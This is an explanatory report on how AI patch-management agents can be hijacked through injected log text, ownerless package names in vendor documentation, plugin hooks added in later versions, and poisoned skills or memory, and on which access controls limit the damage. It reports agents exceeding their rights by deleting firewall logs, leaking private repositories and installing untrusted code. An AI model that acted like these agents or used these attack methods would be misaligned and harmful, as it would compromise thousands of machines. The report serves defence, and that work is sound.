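# Hijacked AI patch-management agents: how malicious updates could spread and how the damage can be limited

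## What does an AI patch-management agent do, and what authority does it hold?

A patch is a change that a publisher makes to software already in use, often to close a security hole. An AI patch-management agent is an AI system that selects, tests, schedules or installs patches on many machines, with some freedom to decide which ones and when. The machines it manages, mostly laptops and servers, are called its endpoints. IT departments automated much of this work long ago, but a language model can now also read the security advisories, support tickets and error logs related to an update and decide how to handle it. Vendors promote these agents for their speed, because attackers now exploit some flaws within hours of disclosure.

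An AI patch-management agent is a security risk because it can order updates for a whole organisation. An update is one of the few legitimate ways for someone outside a machine to run new code on it with full rights, and the agent can do this on every endpoint at once. Attackers abused updates well before language models managed them.

### The path of one update

When the publisher of a PDF reader fixes a flaw, the fix passes through four places before it takes effect. Together, these places make up the update channel.

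An update starts with its publisher, whose developers change the source code and whose build system turns that code into an artefact, the file that machines will install. An artefact can be a package, a disk image, a script or a configuration file. The publisher normally signs it with a private key so that recipients can check which key signed the file and whether anyone altered it afterwards. Anyone who can change the source code, tamper with the build system or use the signing key can change what the update does.

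The publisher then uploads the artefact to a repository, a server that stores software along with an index of names and versions. Publishers can add new versions of their own software. The repository's operators can usually also withdraw or replace files and edit the index.

The management server is next in the chain, and the organisation runs it itself or rents it as a cloud service. It holds an inventory of the endpoints and the rules for which group of machines gets which update, and when. The organisation's administrators control it, and so does anyone who holds their passwords or keys. Most management servers can also send out content that no software publisher made. Automox, which sells endpoint management, offers "Worklets", small automations that can enforce a setting, install software or mitigate a vulnerability on an endpoint, according to Help Net Security's *Automox Mitigation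 Worklets cut endpoint exposure to unpatchable flaws*. An intruder who controls a server with this ability does not need to break into the publisher or the repository.

The last component is the installer, a small service on each endpoint. It contacts the management server at intervals, downloads what the server has assigned to it, checks the signature if the system requires one, and runs the file. Someone with administrator rights on a laptop can tamper with its installer, but this affects only that laptop. An attacker who controls the management server can affect the whole organisation, and one who controls the publisher or the repository can affect every customer who installs the update.

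The installer runs with the highest rights on the machine (the SYSTEM account on Windows, root on Linux and macOS) because it has to replace system files, drivers and shared programs. Operating systems stop ordinary accounts from replacing these, since otherwise any malicious program that a user opened could do so too. The installer also needs these rights to stop and restart services, often at night with nobody logged in. Many packages include scripts that run with the installer's rights during installation. A malicious artefact that gets past the installer's checks can therefore read, change or delete nearly anything on the machine.

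### What the agent consists of

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* divides an agent into a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the paper with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot install anything on its own. Tools are functions, such as "search the tickets" or "create a deployment", that the surrounding software runs when the model outputs a call to them. Memory is text that the software saves from earlier work and feeds back to the model later. Credentials are the keys, tokens and passwords that the software uses to prove its identity to other systems. Each one carries privileges, which are rights to read, change or run something.

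The agent works in a loop. The software assembles a text from the operator's standing instructions, the current task and whatever data seems relevant. The model replies with a request to use a tool. The software runs that tool with the agent's credentials, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model, repeating until the task is done. The privileges therefore belong to the tools and credentials, but the model chooses how to use them, so anyone who can steer its choices can use those privileges too.

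A patch-management agent is easier to steer than it should be because its model receives the operator's instructions, tickets, log extracts and web pages as one run of text. Developers label the parts and train models to give the operator's words more weight. This helps, but the preference is a learned tendency, and nothing in the model's design prevents it from following a sentence in a ticket as an order. A well-written program avoids this problem with a database by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database never executes the input as a command, but language models have no equivalent separation.

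The operator also cannot simply tell the agent to ignore any instruction it finds in data. Advisories consist largely of instructions, such as to install a particular version, restart a service first, or not apply the fix on older hardware, and an agent that ignored them would be useless. The agent has to decide which instructions to follow and which to refuse, using the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead.

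In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in what a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The injection is "indirect" when the text arrives in data rather than from the user. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. They also warn that web searches can return hostile text, and that a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model that called it.

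A hijacked agent follows an attacker's instructions while keeping its own identity and rights. The management server therefore receives what appears to be an ordinary request from a familiar account. The amount of harm depends on the blast radius, which is the set of machines, data and credentials that one compromise can affect.

The same agencies describe a hypothetical scenario in which an organisation gives an update agent broad write access to the file systems of its devices. A malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch on all endpoints and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. It has more rights than patching requires and takes orders from someone who should not be giving them, so the insider does not need to exploit a software flaw.

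### Four degrees of autonomy

"Autonomous patching" can mean almost anything in a brochure, so it helps to pin the term to what an agent can actually do. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, survey language-model agents that run networks and IT systems, and they define each level of autonomy by three components. In their notation, level k is A_k = (T_k^read, T_k^write, G_k): the tools with which the agent can read, the tools with which it can change something, and the gates it cannot bypass, such as policy checks, approvals and rollback rules. They also separate the ability to propose a change from the ability to carry it out. For patching, that gives four degrees:

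1. The agent recommends updates. It has reading tools only, and a person does the rest.
2. The agent prepares updates. It drafts a script, a package or a deployment plan but cannot apply it.
3. The agent installs updates after approval. It has the tool that orders an installation, and a gate holds each order until a person confirms it.
4. The agent installs updates alone, within limits that someone set beforehand.

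An agent's authority increases greatly when it can install updates rather than only prepare them. An agent that waits for approval can hold the same credentials as one that doesn't, with the approval requirement as the only difference. If that requirement is only a line in the model's instructions ("always ask first"), a successful prompt injection may remove it. The requirement still holds after the agent is hijacked if the management server enforces it by refusing any order without a human signature.

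Bilal and colleagues reviewed 185 records, from a search that ran to August 2026, and found that the evidence for safety does not grow along with an agent's authority. The evidence is comparatively strong for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete as systems approach configuration changes and closed-loop operation. Vendors may have better private data, but buyers cannot inspect it.

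### Where current products stand

What follows relies on the makers' own statements, some of them technical documentation and many of them marketing.

Microsoft's agent for Intune, its device-management service, belongs at the first degree. It takes vulnerability data from Microsoft Defender, ranks the flaws and writes step-by-step guidance. An administrator starts each run by hand and applies any fix. According to Microsoft's *Use the Vulnerability Remediation Agent*, even the "Mark as applied" button changes nothing on a device. The agent still influences how fast an update moves, because it recommends sending the update out immediately for any flaw with a severity score of 9.0 or more out of 10. Its credentials have changed. *Use the Vulnerability Remediation Agent* describes it running with the identity and permissions of an administrator's account, whereas Microsoft's *Vulnerability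 Remediation Agent* describes a separate identity, to which the customer delegates read-only roles. The second arrangement is clearly better, because an agent that only needs to read data should not use an account that may be able to change it.

Automox is at the second degree. It uses AI to draft Worklets for flaws that have no patch yet. The company says people review and test each one before it enters the catalogue, and customers choose which to run, on which endpoints and when, according to Help Net Security. Because the AI works on the supplier's side of the update channel, a bad draft that got through review would be offered to many organisations at once. Automox has also moved towards agents on the customer's side. In July 2026 it announced "agentic" creation of patch policies, according to IT Business Net's *UPDATE Automox MCP Server 2.2 Brings Visual Review* (2026). MCP, the Model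 Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect language models to outside tools.

Tanium, whose software manages about 36 million endpoints, has gone from the third degree to the fourth in roughly a year. Tanium (2025) introduced Ask Agent, which carries out endpoint changes from a typed request under human oversight. Its successor, Atlas, runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, as Digitalisation World's *Tanium introduces Tanium Atlas* notes. When an operator gives Atlas a CVE, the public identifier of a known vulnerability, it checks whether the flaw exists in the organisation, works out a fix and applies it within the limits the customer has set. The customer can require a human check or automate the whole process, and an automated fix that causes no trouble in its first stages reaches the entire environment within minutes, according to ASCII.jp's *パッチ適用サイクルを30日から10分に短縮できるか？*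 (2026), a report from the company's November conference. Salivio (2026), in *Tanium makes Atlas AI operating system generally available*, reports that more than 1,300 organisations adopted Atlas in the first six weeks, but that figure does not show how many of them let it install anything without asking.

Axonius, which sells software that inventories IT assets, lets customers choose how much authority its AI "Virtual Workers" have. Help Net Security's *Axonius AI Workforce pairs asset intelligence with automated action* (2026) describes three modes: Off always stops for human approval, Shadow shows what the worker would do, and Live applies the action automatically within set limits. The same product can therefore have different levels of authority in two companies, or in two departments of one company.

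Cato Networks also claims the fourth degree, though its agents deploy attack signatures instead of patches. They reproduce a newly disclosed attack in an isolated environment, write a signature that recognises it in network traffic, test the signature and deploy it to Cato's own cloud. Computer Weekly's *AI agents help Cato slash ‘time-to-protect’ from new CVEs* (2026) reports a claimed best time of 45 minutes under experimental conditions. The agents change nothing on customers' endpoints, so a faulty signature could block legitimate traffic but would not run code on a laptop.

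Some product descriptions don't make clear how much authority the agent has. Tenable says its Hexa AI "triggers remediation" and verifies that patches are properly applied, but "triggers" could mean that it installs a patch or that it opens a ticket for someone else to do so.

Patching can be fully automated without a language model. Fleet (2026) describes a policy engine that compares the software on each device with vulnerability databases and the latest releases, every hour by default, and updates anything outdated. Ivanti likewise describes an automated framework that finds non-compliant endpoints and deploys patches without manual work. Both companies advertise AI elsewhere, but the systems described here follow fixed rules, so a cleverly worded ticket cannot change what they do. They will still install a malicious release if it comes through the expected channel. A language-model agent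 has the same weakness and is also at risk of prompt injection.

The word "approved" can also mislead. Tanium sells a joint product with ServiceNow, whose software handles IT tickets and change requests. The product patches computers "through approved change processes without manual intervention", according to SiliconANGLE's *Tanium and ServiceNow launch joint solution to automate endpoint patching and remediation* (2026). Somebody approved the process, perhaps months ago, but nobody approves the particular update. That places the product at the fourth degree on the scale above, even if the change record lists the update as approved.

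### An organisation with 10,000 endpoints

This report uses the example of an invented organisation with 10,000 endpoints and one patch-management agent built on a language model. The agent reads advisories, tickets and machine logs, picks updates and orders their installation. In the basic version, no person approves individual updates. A network of this size is not unusual. Duke Health, an American hospital system, uses Atlas to help manage more than 60,000 endpoints, about 20,000 of them clinical workstations, according to @IT's *「パッチ適用を10分で完了」も夢じゃない 人間頼みの防御に引導を渡すキーワードは“AI管制塔”？*.

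| What the agent reads | Who can put text there | Tool | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security advisories | Publishers, researchers, anyone whose text the feeds repeat | Web and feed reader | Subscription key |
| Support tickets | Any employee | Ticket search and comments | Service account in the ticket system |
| Machine logs and software inventory | Many of the programs running on an endpoint | Log search | Read-only account |
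| Package listings and release notes | Publishers, repository operators | Search, and download to a test machine | Repository account |
| Installation results | Installers and the packages they run | Order, pause or reverse an installation | Management-server key covering all 10,000 endpoints |

The agent has no account on any of the laptops or servers. It sends an order to the management server, which passes it to the installers, and they run the artefact with the highest rights on each machine. The agent can therefore act as administrator on 10,000 machines, even though an access chart shows it as one service account with access to one server.

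Code that runs on every endpoint can collect credentials for systems the agent was never meant to touch, because laptops hold saved passwords and login sessions, and servers hold the keys to the databases they use. The agent also bases its decisions on text from people and programs that have very few rights. For example, an employee who isn't allowed to install a printer driver can still write a ticket, and the agent that reads it holds the key to the management server.

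## How can an attacker take control of the agent?

The employee with the printer ticket is one of many people who could hijack the agent in the example organisation, and some of the others have no account there at all. They can reach the agent through the text it reads while it works, such as logs, advisories and vendors' documentation. They can also reach it through its own extensions, because many agents load plugins and instructions that outsiders publish and update. (An attacker who has stolen the agent's credentials doesn't need to hijack it, and can send orders to the management server directly.)

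Hostile text works only if the model acts on it, so better training may help the model ignore it. Training does not stop a hostile plugin, which can run commands without involving the model.

### Logs that outsiders can write to

Attackers can put text into machine logs, even though logs look like the safest thing an agent reads. The organisation's own programs write the logs, and outsiders have no permission to edit them, but those programs often copy in outsiders' words. When a visitor asks a website for a page that doesn't exist, or tries to log in under an unknown name, the server records the failure and what the visitor typed, because engineers need that detail to work out what went wrong. Anyone who can visit the site can therefore put a sentence of their choice into its logs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes telemetry, the collective term for logs, performance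 metrics and records of requests, as "an observation channel that an adversary can write to".

In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (USENIX Security Symposium, 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested whether this is enough to control an agent that runs IT systems. (AIOps means AI in IT operations.) The paper assumes a weak attacker, who has no privileged account, doesn't know which model or agent the target uses, and can only use the target's public website or programming interface as any visitor could. The agent must be able to read telemetry that includes something visitors submit. Most online services that use such an agent would meet this condition.

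The researchers' tool searches the site for places that accept input, then sends requests that will fail, each containing the attacker's text. The failed requests put the text into the logs, and enough of them set off an alert, which starts the agent's investigation. The agent searches the logs for the cause of the errors and finds the attacker's text, which contains an explanation and a fix. Against one test application, 120 requests left the attacker's text in 29 telemetry entries.

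The text works because it gives the agent what it was looking for, a plausible cause for the errors and a recommended repair, and doesn't look like an order. Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking" because the attacker plants an easy way to finish the task and the agent takes it. They also tested ten familiar prompt-injection phrases, such as the ones that tell a model to ignore its previous instructions. None of them worked, even in the setting that was otherwise easiest for the attacker. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of those runs and ignored it in another 42.9%. A vendor demonstration in which an agent ignores such phrases is therefore little evidence that it would resist a less obvious attack.

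The main experiment used two agent designs, two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three test applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking service. In each run, the attacker tried to get the agent to choose one of three harmful repairs: adding a software repository the attacker controlled, downgrading a service to a version with known flaws, or weakening a security setting. Patch-management agents routinely choose repositories and versions, so the results apply to them quite directly. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials in all, and counted an attack as successful when the agent's final answer matched the repair the attacker wanted. They used another model, o4-mini, to compare the two, checked 20 of its judgments by hand and found no mistakes.

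The attack succeeded in 90% of trials on average (the paper's count of 20 failed runs gives 89%). These are the rates for each part of the set-up:

| Part of the set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Social network | 97% |
| Online shop | 92% |
| Hotel booking | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Downgrade to a vulnerable version | 93% |
| Add the attacker's repository | 88% |
| Weaken a security setting | 88% |

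The attack succeeded about equally often against the two agent designs, at 91% and 89%. What the application logged made more difference. The hotel service recorded only the web addresses of visitors' requests, and the encoding of those addresses garbled the attacker's text, so the agent often ignored it. The researchers also tested agents that inspect the system on a schedule rather than in response to an alert. Even with the combination that had resisted best, the attack worked in 11 of 15 runs.

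The 90% figure counts agents that proposed the attacker's repair. Where a person has to approve repairs, the reviewer would have rejected some of those proposals. Pasquini and colleagues note that agents often added true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had never supplied. Those details could make the diagnosis more convincing to a reviewer, though the experiment included no human reviewers. Both models tested are also well behind those of late 2026. GPT-4.1 resisted the attack more often than GPT-4o, and newer models may do better again. The study is strong evidence that the mechanism works, but it gives little indication of how often the attack would succeed against a product bought today.

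### Cleaning the logs before the agent reads them

The same researchers built a defence, AIOpsShield, that removes outsiders' text from the telemetry. Before deploying the agent, the organisation runs the attack tool against its own application, with a harmless marker in place of the attacker's text. The marker shows up in the parts of the telemetry that outsiders can write to. For each entry containing the marker, a language model drafts a template that separates the fixed parts, such as the error code, from the fields that outsiders control. When the agent later requests logs, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels. An unknown username becomes something like "User#12", and the same name always gets the same label, so the agent can still link fifty errors to one visitor.

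The researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, and none succeeded. Cleaning the logs had little effect on the agent's normal performance. On 12 routine troubleshooting tasks, each run three times without any attack, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs with the raw logs and 17 with the cleaned ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

Pasquini and colleagues name several gaps in the defence. It covers only the log entries the organisation found during set-up, so a new feature that logs visitors' input in a new place would need a new template. Some entries have no regular structure for a template to capture. An attacker who can poison one of the agent's tools, or another source it reads, bypasses the cleaning.

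AIOpsShield works because an agent can diagnose a fault without knowing what a visitor typed. A patch-management agent, however, needs the text that outsiders write in advisories, release notes and support tickets. The organisation with 10,000 endpoints could therefore use AIOpsShield to clean its machine logs and still have most of its exposure left. Tickets are worse than logs in one respect, because whoever writes a ticket decides both what the agent reads and when it starts work.

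### Documentation that names software nobody owns

Vendor documentation can mislead an agent even if everyone who wrote it was honest. Many websites now publish an llms.txt file, which describes the site's contents for AI systems. Software vendors use it to point agents to manuals that name packages to install. Schneier (2026) relays an experiment by researchers at an Israeli startup in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*. The podcast AI Security Ops links to a report on the experiment under the title *Data Became Code*.

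The researchers scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 of these files. In 120 of the files, each on a different domain (about 2% of those scanned), they found at least one package or domain name that nobody had registered. They then registered a handful of the names and published packages that, when run, only contacted the researchers' server and recorded which program had started the installation. The first contact came within an hour, from inside a Fortune 500 company. A few dozen more followed from other large companies and from startups. The programs that had started the installations included coding agents built on Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

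The agents had treated any name in a vendor's own documentation as belonging to that vendor, but package registries give an unclaimed name to whoever registers it first. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, distinguishes this from prompt injection because the instruction can be completely benign when the vendor writes it and become dangerous only when a stranger claims the name. A filter that looks for hostile text would not detect such an instruction.

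These numbers don't give a success rate, since they leave out the agents that read the same files and installed nothing. Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, the largest study of llms.txt files, found that 28% of 137,210 domains published one and that 97% of those files never received a request, as Common Crawl notes. This is less reassuring for patch management, because an agent that deliberately looks up a vendor's installation instructions is likely to be one of the few readers.

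Models can also supply a wrong package name without an attacker's influence. Spracklen and colleagues found in 2025 that models asked to write code invented package names at rates from 5.2% for commercial models to 21.7% for open-source ones. An attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and wait for an agent to install it, a practice known as slopsquatting. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* repeated the test on five newer models, the earliest from October 2025, and found much lower rates overall, but the models still invented names that attackers could register. An agent that can install only from the organisation's own list of packages avoids both problems, as long as the agent can't add to the list.

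### Plugins that change after approval

A patch-management agent is itself software and receives updates. Researchers call the software around the model the harness. Many harnesses accept plugins from public marketplaces, and a plugin can contain lifecycle hooks. A hook is a setting that makes the harness run a command whenever a particular event occurs, such as the start of a session or a change to a file. Developers use hooks for logging and for enforcing rules. The harness runs the command itself, and the command may never appear in the model's input.

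*A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines hooks that arrive in an update. The attacker publishes a harmless plugin, lets people install it, and later releases a new version with a hostile hook. In a demonstration on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the updated plugin loaded three new hooks without any notice to the user or request for approval. The harness applied the user's approval of the original plugin to all later versions.

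The researchers built a tool called HookPry to automate the attack and wrote 40 test cases covering ten kinds of harm, including stealing credentials, tampering with source code and raising the agent's own privileges. They ran every case on 25 combinations of seven harnesses and five model services, for a total of 1,000 runs, all in disposable environments with invented data. A run counted as a success only if an outside check confirmed the full effect. By that standard, 770 runs succeeded, 34 partly succeeded and 196 failed. No harness explicitly blocked any of the runs.

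Success rates ranged from 52.5% on Claude Code to 92.5% on Hermes. They varied at least as much with the attacker's goal:

| Goal of the hook | Average success across seven harnesses |
|---|---|
| Raise the agent's privileges | 93.5% |
| Use the machine's computing power | 93.4% |
| Collect credentials | 85.0% |
| Survive on the machine for later use | 55.3% |
| Let an outsider control the machine remotely | 41.7% |

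Li and colleagues attribute the two lowest figures to network rules, file-system restrictions and isolation. These conventional controls, which are unrelated to language models, reduced the attack's success more than any choice of model did. On Claude Code, OpenClaw and OpenAI's Codex CLI, success rates varied little between models, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points or less. They varied more on the other four harnesses because some hooks run only when the agent uses a certain tool, and models differ in how often they use it.

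A second experiment compared hooks that act directly with hooks that only insert hostile text for the model to act on. On the same 50 targets, the direct hooks succeeded 46 times and the text-inserting hooks 28 times. The model cannot account for the whole difference, because the text-inserting hook never started in 12 of its 22 failures, so the model can have stopped at most ten attacks.

Scanning the plugins helped only partly. The researchers tested three scanners on 40 malicious plugins and 40 harmless ones. Microsoft Defender, a general antivirus program, found none of the malicious plugins. Semgrep, a code scanner that the researchers set up with five general rules, found 19. A set of eight rules that they wrote specifically for hooks found 20. Together, the three scanners found 21 and missed the other 19 (47.5%). There were no false alarms, but the harmless plugins were simple artificial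 ones, and real plugins would be harder to tell apart from attacks.

Asking for approval again is the more promising remedy. If a harness doesn't let a new hook inherit the plugin's old approval, the hook doesn't load and the attack fails. Li and colleagues list a 0% success rate for this case, but that figure follows from the definition and wasn't measured. In practice, users would see a request to approve the new hook, and some would approve it.

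The 77% also applies only after the victim has installed the plugin and accepted the update. Nobody knows how often that would happen, so the figure is not the chance that a given company falls victim. The study is also a preprint. The tested harnesses are general-purpose or coding agents. An IT department that builds its own patch-management agent on one of them is exposed to this attack, but a patch-management product that accepts no outside plugins is not.

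### Skills, instruction files and memory

Some extensions are mostly prose. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of job, such as updating a database server. An instruction file holds standing orders for a project or a machine, and the harness adds it to the model's input at the start of each session. Both carry more authority than a ticket or a log entry because the harness presents them to the model as the operator's wishes.

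That is reasonable only if nobody except the operator can write them, and often other people can. Skills, like plugins, come from public collections. Li and colleagues cite a February 2026 report by the security company Snyk, which according to its title found prompt injection in 36% of its sample and 1,467 malicious payloads. (Snyk sells products that protect against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.) They also cite Check Point Research, which reported in the same month that project files for Claude Code could let an attacker run code and steal access tokens. An instruction file is usually an ordinary file on a disk, so any program with write access to its folder can change it. Suppose the example organisation's agent tests new packages on the machine where its instruction file is stored. A malicious package could rewrite that file during the test, so that even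 if the agent rejected the package, it would judge the next one by the attacker's rules.

Memory has a similar weakness that is harder to see. For example, the agent might read a ticket that falsely names a repository as the company's approved source for printer drivers, and save a summary. When the harness feeds that summary back to the model a month later, the claim looks like something the agent established itself. Deleting the original ticket doesn't remove the summary, which can mislead the agent each time the agent recalls it. Recording where each memory came from would at least let staff find and delete everything a hostile ticket left behind.

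### How far filters and training help

Pasquini and colleagues tested three filters that inspect text before the model reads it, and all three missed most of the attacks. They ran each filter on every line of their poisoned telemetry. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none of the attacks, and DataSentinel, a research system trained against attackers who adapt, caught 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean lines. Such filters learn to recognise instructions to a model, and a false diagnosis in an error log contains little that looks like an instruction.

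After some retraining, the filters would probably catch this version of the attack. But an attacker can change the wording, and the evidence on how well retrained filters handle reworded attacks is discouraging.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers from a model. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had usually tested with a fixed collection of known attacks or with general attack programs that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and other optimisation methods, and also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time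 against most of the defences, and none proved robust.

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks can be misleading, as the results for two defences show. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data to keep the model on task. On a standard set of attacks, the attackers' success rates were as low as 1%. When the researchers let a search program adapt its attacks, the rates rose above 95% for both defences. Human competitors found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

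Three of the 12 defences trained the model to resist injections instead of adding a warning to its input, and attacks got past these too. This is partly because training teaches a model from examples, and an attacker can look for an injection unlike those examples.

These results assume an attacker with a lot of computing power and, in some tests, access to the inner workings of the model. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken without considering how much money or time that would take, so a filter may still deter an attacker with little of either. Filters and training also stop well-known attacks, as the ten stock phrases in the telemetry study suggest, and this is useful because many attackers copy what they find online. But having a filter on an agent's input doesn't justify letting the agent install software on 10,000 machines.

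The defences in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved since. But the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a working attack on Claude Code and Codex CLI with 2026 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the attack, text hidden in a software library's source code hijacks the agent that is checking the library for security problems. This proof of concept shows that such text can hijack agents running current models, but not how often it would succeed.

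### What a 1% success rate amounts to

Suppose a much better agent resists 99% of injection attempts. If an attacker makes n independent attempts, each with chance p of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, that chance is about 50% after 69 attempts and 63% after 100. If the agent were ten times more resistant, with p at 0.1%, the chance after 100 attempts would fall to about 10%, but after 1,000 attempts it would again be about 63%. Making many attempts through logs takes little effort, because a script can send thousands of failing requests in an hour, and one success may be enough to install something on every endpoint.

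The assumption that attempts are independent is often wrong, and it can overstate or understate the risk. A 1% average could mean that every wording works one time in a hundred, or that one wording in a hundred works every time and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who repeats a single wording 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. An attacker who tries 100 different wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works every time. That wording would probably also work on the product's other customers, since they run the same model with much the same instructions. For the customers as a group, this is worse than independent failures, because they could all fail on the same day.

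Attackers also learn. If they can see how the agent responds, or can buy the same product and practise on it, their hundredth attempt will be better than their first, and the formula's figure will be too low. Practising on a private copy leaves no trace in the victim's logs, so the victim may see only one attempt.

Defenders can lower an attacker's overall chance of success by reacting to failed attempts, which means the attempts are no longer independent. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and staff notice the attempts and cut the attacker off after the tenth, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 10%. To notice them, staff need a tool that reports failed injections, and two of the three filters in the telemetry study reported none.

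## Which access-control failures give a hijacked agent an administrator's reach?

An attacker who hijacks an agent can use whatever rights the agent already had. In most of the cases below, someone had granted those rights for a sensible reason. The best-known account of this problem is almost forty years old and concerns a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run.

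### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers shared a compiler, which recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

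Every check worked as designed. According to Hardy, the compiler "serves two masters" because it had one set of rights from the customer who ran it and another from the operators, with no way to specify which set it was using. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it but became wrong when the operators added the extra permission.

Security researchers now call a program a "confused deputy" if it has more rights than its caller and is tricked into using them on the caller's behalf. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the term by four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege because of that request.

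In the organisation with 10,000 endpoints, the employee who can't install a printer driver writes a ticket, and the agent orders the installation. The management server confirms that the agent's key is valid and passes the order on. The key identifies the program that sent the order, but not the employee who asked for it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of up to five parties: the human user, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tool that acts. A valid credential identifies only one party in that chain and doesn't show whether the person at the start was entitled to the action.

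*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formally states the rule that an agent should act with its user's permissions instead of its own. This would stop the employee with the ticket. It helps less when a schedule or an advisory triggers the agent, because then there is no user whose permissions it could use.

Tymshare first tried letting the compiler choose which of its two sets of rights to use for each file, but Hardy found that some programs soon needed more than two sets. If a language model made the choice, the attacker's text could also influence it. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that name a resource and carry the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file without having the right to use that file. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access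 control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and conventional access control are fundamentally different.

### The update agent and the firewall logs

The update agent in the scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is a confused deputy too. It used its broad write access to delete the firewall logs because an insider had added that to a request for a patch. Those logs record network connections, so deleting them can hide an intrusion. The agencies' own recommendations include four checks that would have changed the outcome:

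1. The system could have compared the caller's identity with a list of people allowed to give such orders. This would have stopped the whole request, though not the same request from a dishonest member of the IT group.
2. A central policy service could have decided on each action separately. It could have allowed the patch and refused the deletion, which has nothing to do with patching.
3. The agent could have had no write access to logs. The deletion would then have failed whoever asked for it and however convincing the request was.
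4. The system could have held any request to delete logs until a person approved it. This would have caught the deletion even if the first three checks had failed, provided the reviewer was paying attention.

If the insider had asked for a malicious package instead, the last two checks would have made no difference, because installing software is the agent's job. The second check would have helped only if the policy covered which packages the agent may install.

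All four checks also have to run outside the model, where a prompt injection can't remove them.

### Rights wider than the task

Agents often get too many rights during a trial. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, a vendor-written article, describes how this usually happens. To show that an agent is useful, a team connects it through an existing service account or key. After a successful trial, the agent moves into production with its original access, and each new task adds more. Removing a right might break something, and keeping it causes no visible trouble.

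ITPro gives the example of GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents on the code-hosting service GitHub. Security researchers showed that a routine issue, the kind of message people post to report a bug, could lead an agent to copy information from private repositories into public comments. The agent had access to both the untrusted message and the private repositories, and it could post publicly. An agent that answers public bug reports seldom needs access to private repositories, and without that access this one could not have leaked their contents.

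The agencies' update agent also had more access than it needed, because it could write to the file system. On a managed endpoint, the installer writes the files, so an agent that orders installations through a management server doesn't need that access.

### Permissions checked once

A permission that was reasonable when granted can be wrong by the time the agent uses it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision if a system checks permissions only at start-up. In their example, an organisation adds an outside scheduling component to a customer-support agent and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker later compromises the component and, because the agent still relies on the stored decision, can use sensitive account functions that should have needed a fresh check each time.

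Patching is especially exposed to permissions that outlast the reason for granting them, because a rollout can last for days. An agent that gets permission on Monday to install a browser update might still have it on Thursday, after staff have withdrawn the update because it crashes. The plugins that gained hostile hooks in a later version exploited much the same weakness, since the user's approval of the first version carried over to the later one.

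Many agents are built on frameworks that check very little when the model asks to use a tool. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a particular call is allowed with the values it contains. With these defaults, a framework would check that a patch-management agent may order installations, but not which package it orders, from which repository, or for how many machines.

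Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap by replacing the hijacked model with a fixed output that requested changing a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change in a mock payment system, but a separate check against the operator's list of accounts blocked it. A companion sandbox test of 27 models measured how often real models attempt the unauthorised action, which the fixed output could not show. Cheaper models attempted it in 60.3% of cases on average, and flagship models in 18.9%.

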